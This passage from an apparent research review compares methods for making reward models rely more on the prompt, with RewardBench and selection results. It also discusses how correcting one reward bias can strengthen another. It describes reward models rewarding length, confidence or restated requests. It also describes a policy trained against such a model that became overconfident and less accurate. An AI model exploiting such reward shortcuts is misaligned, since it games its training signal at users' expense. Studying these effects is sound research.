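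Suppose two pairs both have a reward gap of 0.5. In one, the prompt-free gap is −1 and the prompt adds 1.5. In the other, the prompt-free gap is 2 and the prompt subtracts 1.5. Ordinary training treats the pairs identically because the loss depends only on the total gap. The algorithm trains on the first pair and holds back the second, where an update might strengthen an already excessive preference for the chosen response. The drawback is that it also holds back pairs in which the chosen response is better under any prompt.

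Mao and colleagues compared three ways of training a reward model, using 300,000 pairs from the collection that Liu and colleagues used. With LLaMA-3-8B as the base model, the RewardBench average was 0.72 for ordinary training, 0.77 for RRM and 0.82 for Mao and colleagues' method. With Mistral-7B, the averages were 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

They tested reward models trained on SHP in two uses. When the models chose the best of 32 responses, the controlled win rate was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with their method. After DPO, the rates were 30.5%, 39.5% and 40.6%, so their method led RRM by 1.1 points instead of 3.6.

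Two experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model examined shortcuts more closely. In the first, the chosen response was longer in 80% of the training pairs. The RewardBench average was 50.6% after ordinary training and 55.8% with the proposed method. Most of the improvement was in ordinary chat and safety. On the difficult chat pairs, accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

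The second was the experiment from the first section, in which an added sentence about length reverses the label. On that mixture of pairs, their method scored 51.6% on RewardBench, against 46.4% for ordinary training and close to the 52.0% from the original pairs alone. The model may have learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, or it may have learned less from the reversed pairs, because Mao and colleagues explain that the method prioritised the original pairs, which are harder to learn. RewardBench scores can't distinguish these explanations, because its prompts don't contain the added sentences. Accuracy on held-out reversed pairs would have shown which was right.

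### Predicting the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a prompt should be easy to recover from a response that addresses it. They represent each response by a small number of active features from inside a language model and train a simple decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from those features. The training set has 20,000 prompts, each with four responses from different sources, so that differences in style average out and what the responses share is likely to reflect the prompt.

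The decoder's squared error, $s(x,y)$, is low when the response points clearly to its prompt. Lu and colleagues add it to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta r + k\,[\,s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\,]\big)$$

The constant $k$ sets the strength of the effect. For a pair with a reward gap of 1, the slope of the loss has size 0.27 in ordinary training. If the chosen response has the lower error and the added term is −1, the slope rises to 0.50, so the model learns more from the pair. If the chosen response has the higher error and the term is 1, the slope falls to 0.12. As a result, the trained model favours responses that indicate what their prompts were.

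This goes wrong when the right response doesn't do what the prompt asks. If a user wants instructions for a weapon, the question is harder to infer from a brief refusal than from a harmful answer. The refusal then has the higher error, and the added term would push the model towards the harmful answer. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the term off whenever the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold. The model learns from these pairs, about 7% of the training pairs, in the ordinary way.

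The switch only partly solves the problem. For a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, the share of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, but safety accuracy fell from 89.73% to 88.24%. With the 2-billion-parameter version, safety accuracy fell from 83.24% to 79.05%. The reported models use the value of $k$ that performed best, which may somewhat overstate the results. The gain in use was small. In best-of-8 selection, the controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, and the uncontrolled rate stayed at 40.99%.

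The rewriting test comes closer to measuring use of the prompt. A language model wrote two longer versions of each good response to a request for help, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly. The ordinary 9B reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing, and the new one preferred it 64.2% of the time. The test used about 100 responses, so the difference is only about twice its standard error, and each score comes from that model's best epoch. The drifting version may also seem less coherent even to a reader who hasn't seen the prompt. Scoring the same rewrites without the prompt would show whether the new model needed it to notice the drift.

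Lu and colleagues also found that the decoder's error picked out the original over a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, but picked the chosen response over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. They take this to mean that the error adds something the human labels lack. But the result also makes the method harder to interpret, since the error predicted which response people preferred only about as well as chance.

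### RRM in other researchers' experiments

RRM is the only one of these methods that all three groups tested, so its results give some idea of how well such gains replicate. *RRM* and the Lu experiments used Gemma-2 models, and Mao and colleagues used LLaMA-3-8B. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent after ordinary training and after RRM. The average weights each category equally.

| Experiment | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
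|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 9B | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 | 80.6 → 84.2 |
| Mao and colleagues, 8B | 50 → 56 | 67 → 75 | 78 → 82 | 72 → 77 |
| Lu and colleagues, 9B | 63.4 → 68.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 | 83.1 → 84.4 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2B | 54.8 → 57.2 | 83.2 → 68.9 | 66.2 → 79.5 | 75.5 → 75.5 |

Scores on difficult chat improved in every experiment. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which presents a different training method, also describes RRM's augmentation as effective. But scores on safety and reasoning each rose in some experiments and fell in others, and the smallest model's average score didn't change.

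RRM's labelling rule may explain the lower safety scores. For a harmful prompt, the rejected response is often one that complies, and the rule ranks it above any response borrowed from another prompt. The model could learn to score harmful answers above irrelevant ones, and a refusal can look irrelevant. However, Lu and colleagues also had to adapt RRM to a model that scores responses separately, so that change may be responsible instead.

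### What the accuracy gains leave unproved

The argument for these methods is that training makes the model rely more on the prompt, which in turn makes it work better. The three groups' main results concern the second step. They report accuracy and win rates, but not verdict agreement before and after training.

Mao and colleagues come closest to measuring the first step. For the two small experiments with altered data, they plot the prompt-free and prompt-related parts of the reward gap during training. With their method, the pairs cluster where the prompt-related part is positive and the prompt-free part is small. But the method selects pairs by the prompt-free part, so it should be expected to control that part. The plots also cover training data for a 1-billion-parameter model.

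Without the first step, the gains could have other explanations. RRM's training data are more balanced in length, which by itself would reduce a preference for long responses. Higher accuracy on RewardBench doesn't show that a model uses the prompt more either, because the responses in some of the benchmark's pairs contain clues to which one is preferred, such as the answer formats in the maths section.

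A stronger experiment would train several copies of a reward model with each method, using the same number of examples, and include a control with balanced lengths but no borrowed responses. It would then measure agreement on pairs that can't be judged without the prompt, accuracy on label-reversing items and performance in best-of-N selection. If the new method improved selection more than the control did, and only in copies that had also become more responsive to the prompt, it would be reasonable to attribute the improvement to greater use of the prompt.

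### Comparing existing models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the drop in a reward model's scores under wrong prompts predicts how well the model selects data. They had each of nine models select the 30% of HelpSteer responses it scored highest, across all prompts, and judged each selection by its average human helpfulness rating on a scale from 0 to 4. The model with the largest drop and the model with the highest RewardBench accuracy both selected responses rated lower than the best selection, with reported shortfalls of between 0.04 and 0.09 points.

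They don't specify which dataset the falls in that comparison come from, and it matters. When the falls are also measured on HelpSteer, ArmoRM has the largest one and makes the best selection. The six main models line up quite well:

| Reward model | Fall under random prompts (standard deviations) | Average rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 3.95 | 3.33 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.57 | 3.31 |
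| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.45 | 3.27 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.05 | 3.24 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 2.63 | 3.28 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.19 | 3.20 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83. However, the top two models were both trained on HelpSteer ratings, which probably helped them, and the correlation among the other four is only 0.4. A random selection would average 2.83, so all six models are useful, and the differences between them are small by comparison.

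Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained models that share a base model and data source and differ only in how they learn. The figures below are averages over five copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The falls come from HelpSteer2 and the other columns from HelpSteer.

| Training objective | Fall under random prompts | Accuracy on pairs | Average rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
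| Predict each response's rating | 2.76 | 68.1% | 3.22 |
| Bradley-Terry with rating margins | 2.60 | 66.8% | 3.07 |
| Bradley-Terry | 2.01 | 66.8% | 3.04 |
| Predict 1 for chosen, 0 for rejected | 1.95 | 62.9% | 3.05 |

The two Bradley-Terry versions were equally accurate on pairs, although one had a noticeably larger fall. The model trained on ratings had the largest fall and was clearly the best at selecting across prompts, 0.18 points above ordinary Bradley-Terry training. But when each model only had to pick the best of four responses to the same prompt, the difference shrank to 0.016 points, with a 95% interval from −0.021 to 0.055.

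A likely reason for the advantage in selecting data is that training a reward model to predict ratings fixes the prompt shift $b(x)$, which Bradley-Terry training leaves free. The shift is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared, and a test of verdict agreement couldn't have predicted the advantage.

Better-rated data may not lead to a better language model either. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on two quite different selections from the same pool, one made with the raw scores and the other after subtracting each prompt's average score. Judges had no preference between the two models.

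### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Even a successful correction can make a reward model worse in use, if the model has a second bias that the first one was hiding. In this invented example, a reward model adds points for length and for a confident tone to a response's true quality:

| Response | Quality | Length points | Confidence points | Original score | Score without length points |
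|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, long | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| B, confident | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C, plain | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Removing the length points corrects the ranking on a benchmark that compares A with C. But in best-of-3 selection, it changes the winner from A to B, so the user gets a worse response than before.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The penalty shortened responses, as intended, but the language model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original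 levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a real correction from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. This is because optimisation produces new responses, and the test set may contain few like them. Verdict agreement on fixed pairs appears to have the same limitation.

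A reward model trained to make more use of the prompt could instead learn an obvious shortcut that combines prompt and response, such as favoring responses that restate the user's request. Lu and colleagues' method might encourage this, because a response that repeats the question makes the prompt easy to recover. As with word overlap, verdict agreement would then fall, which would look like better use of the prompt.

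Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two language models, in best-of-N selection or further training, and measuring how length, confidence, flattery and correctness change. For a model trained to use the prompt, the tester should also measure how much of each response repeats the request.
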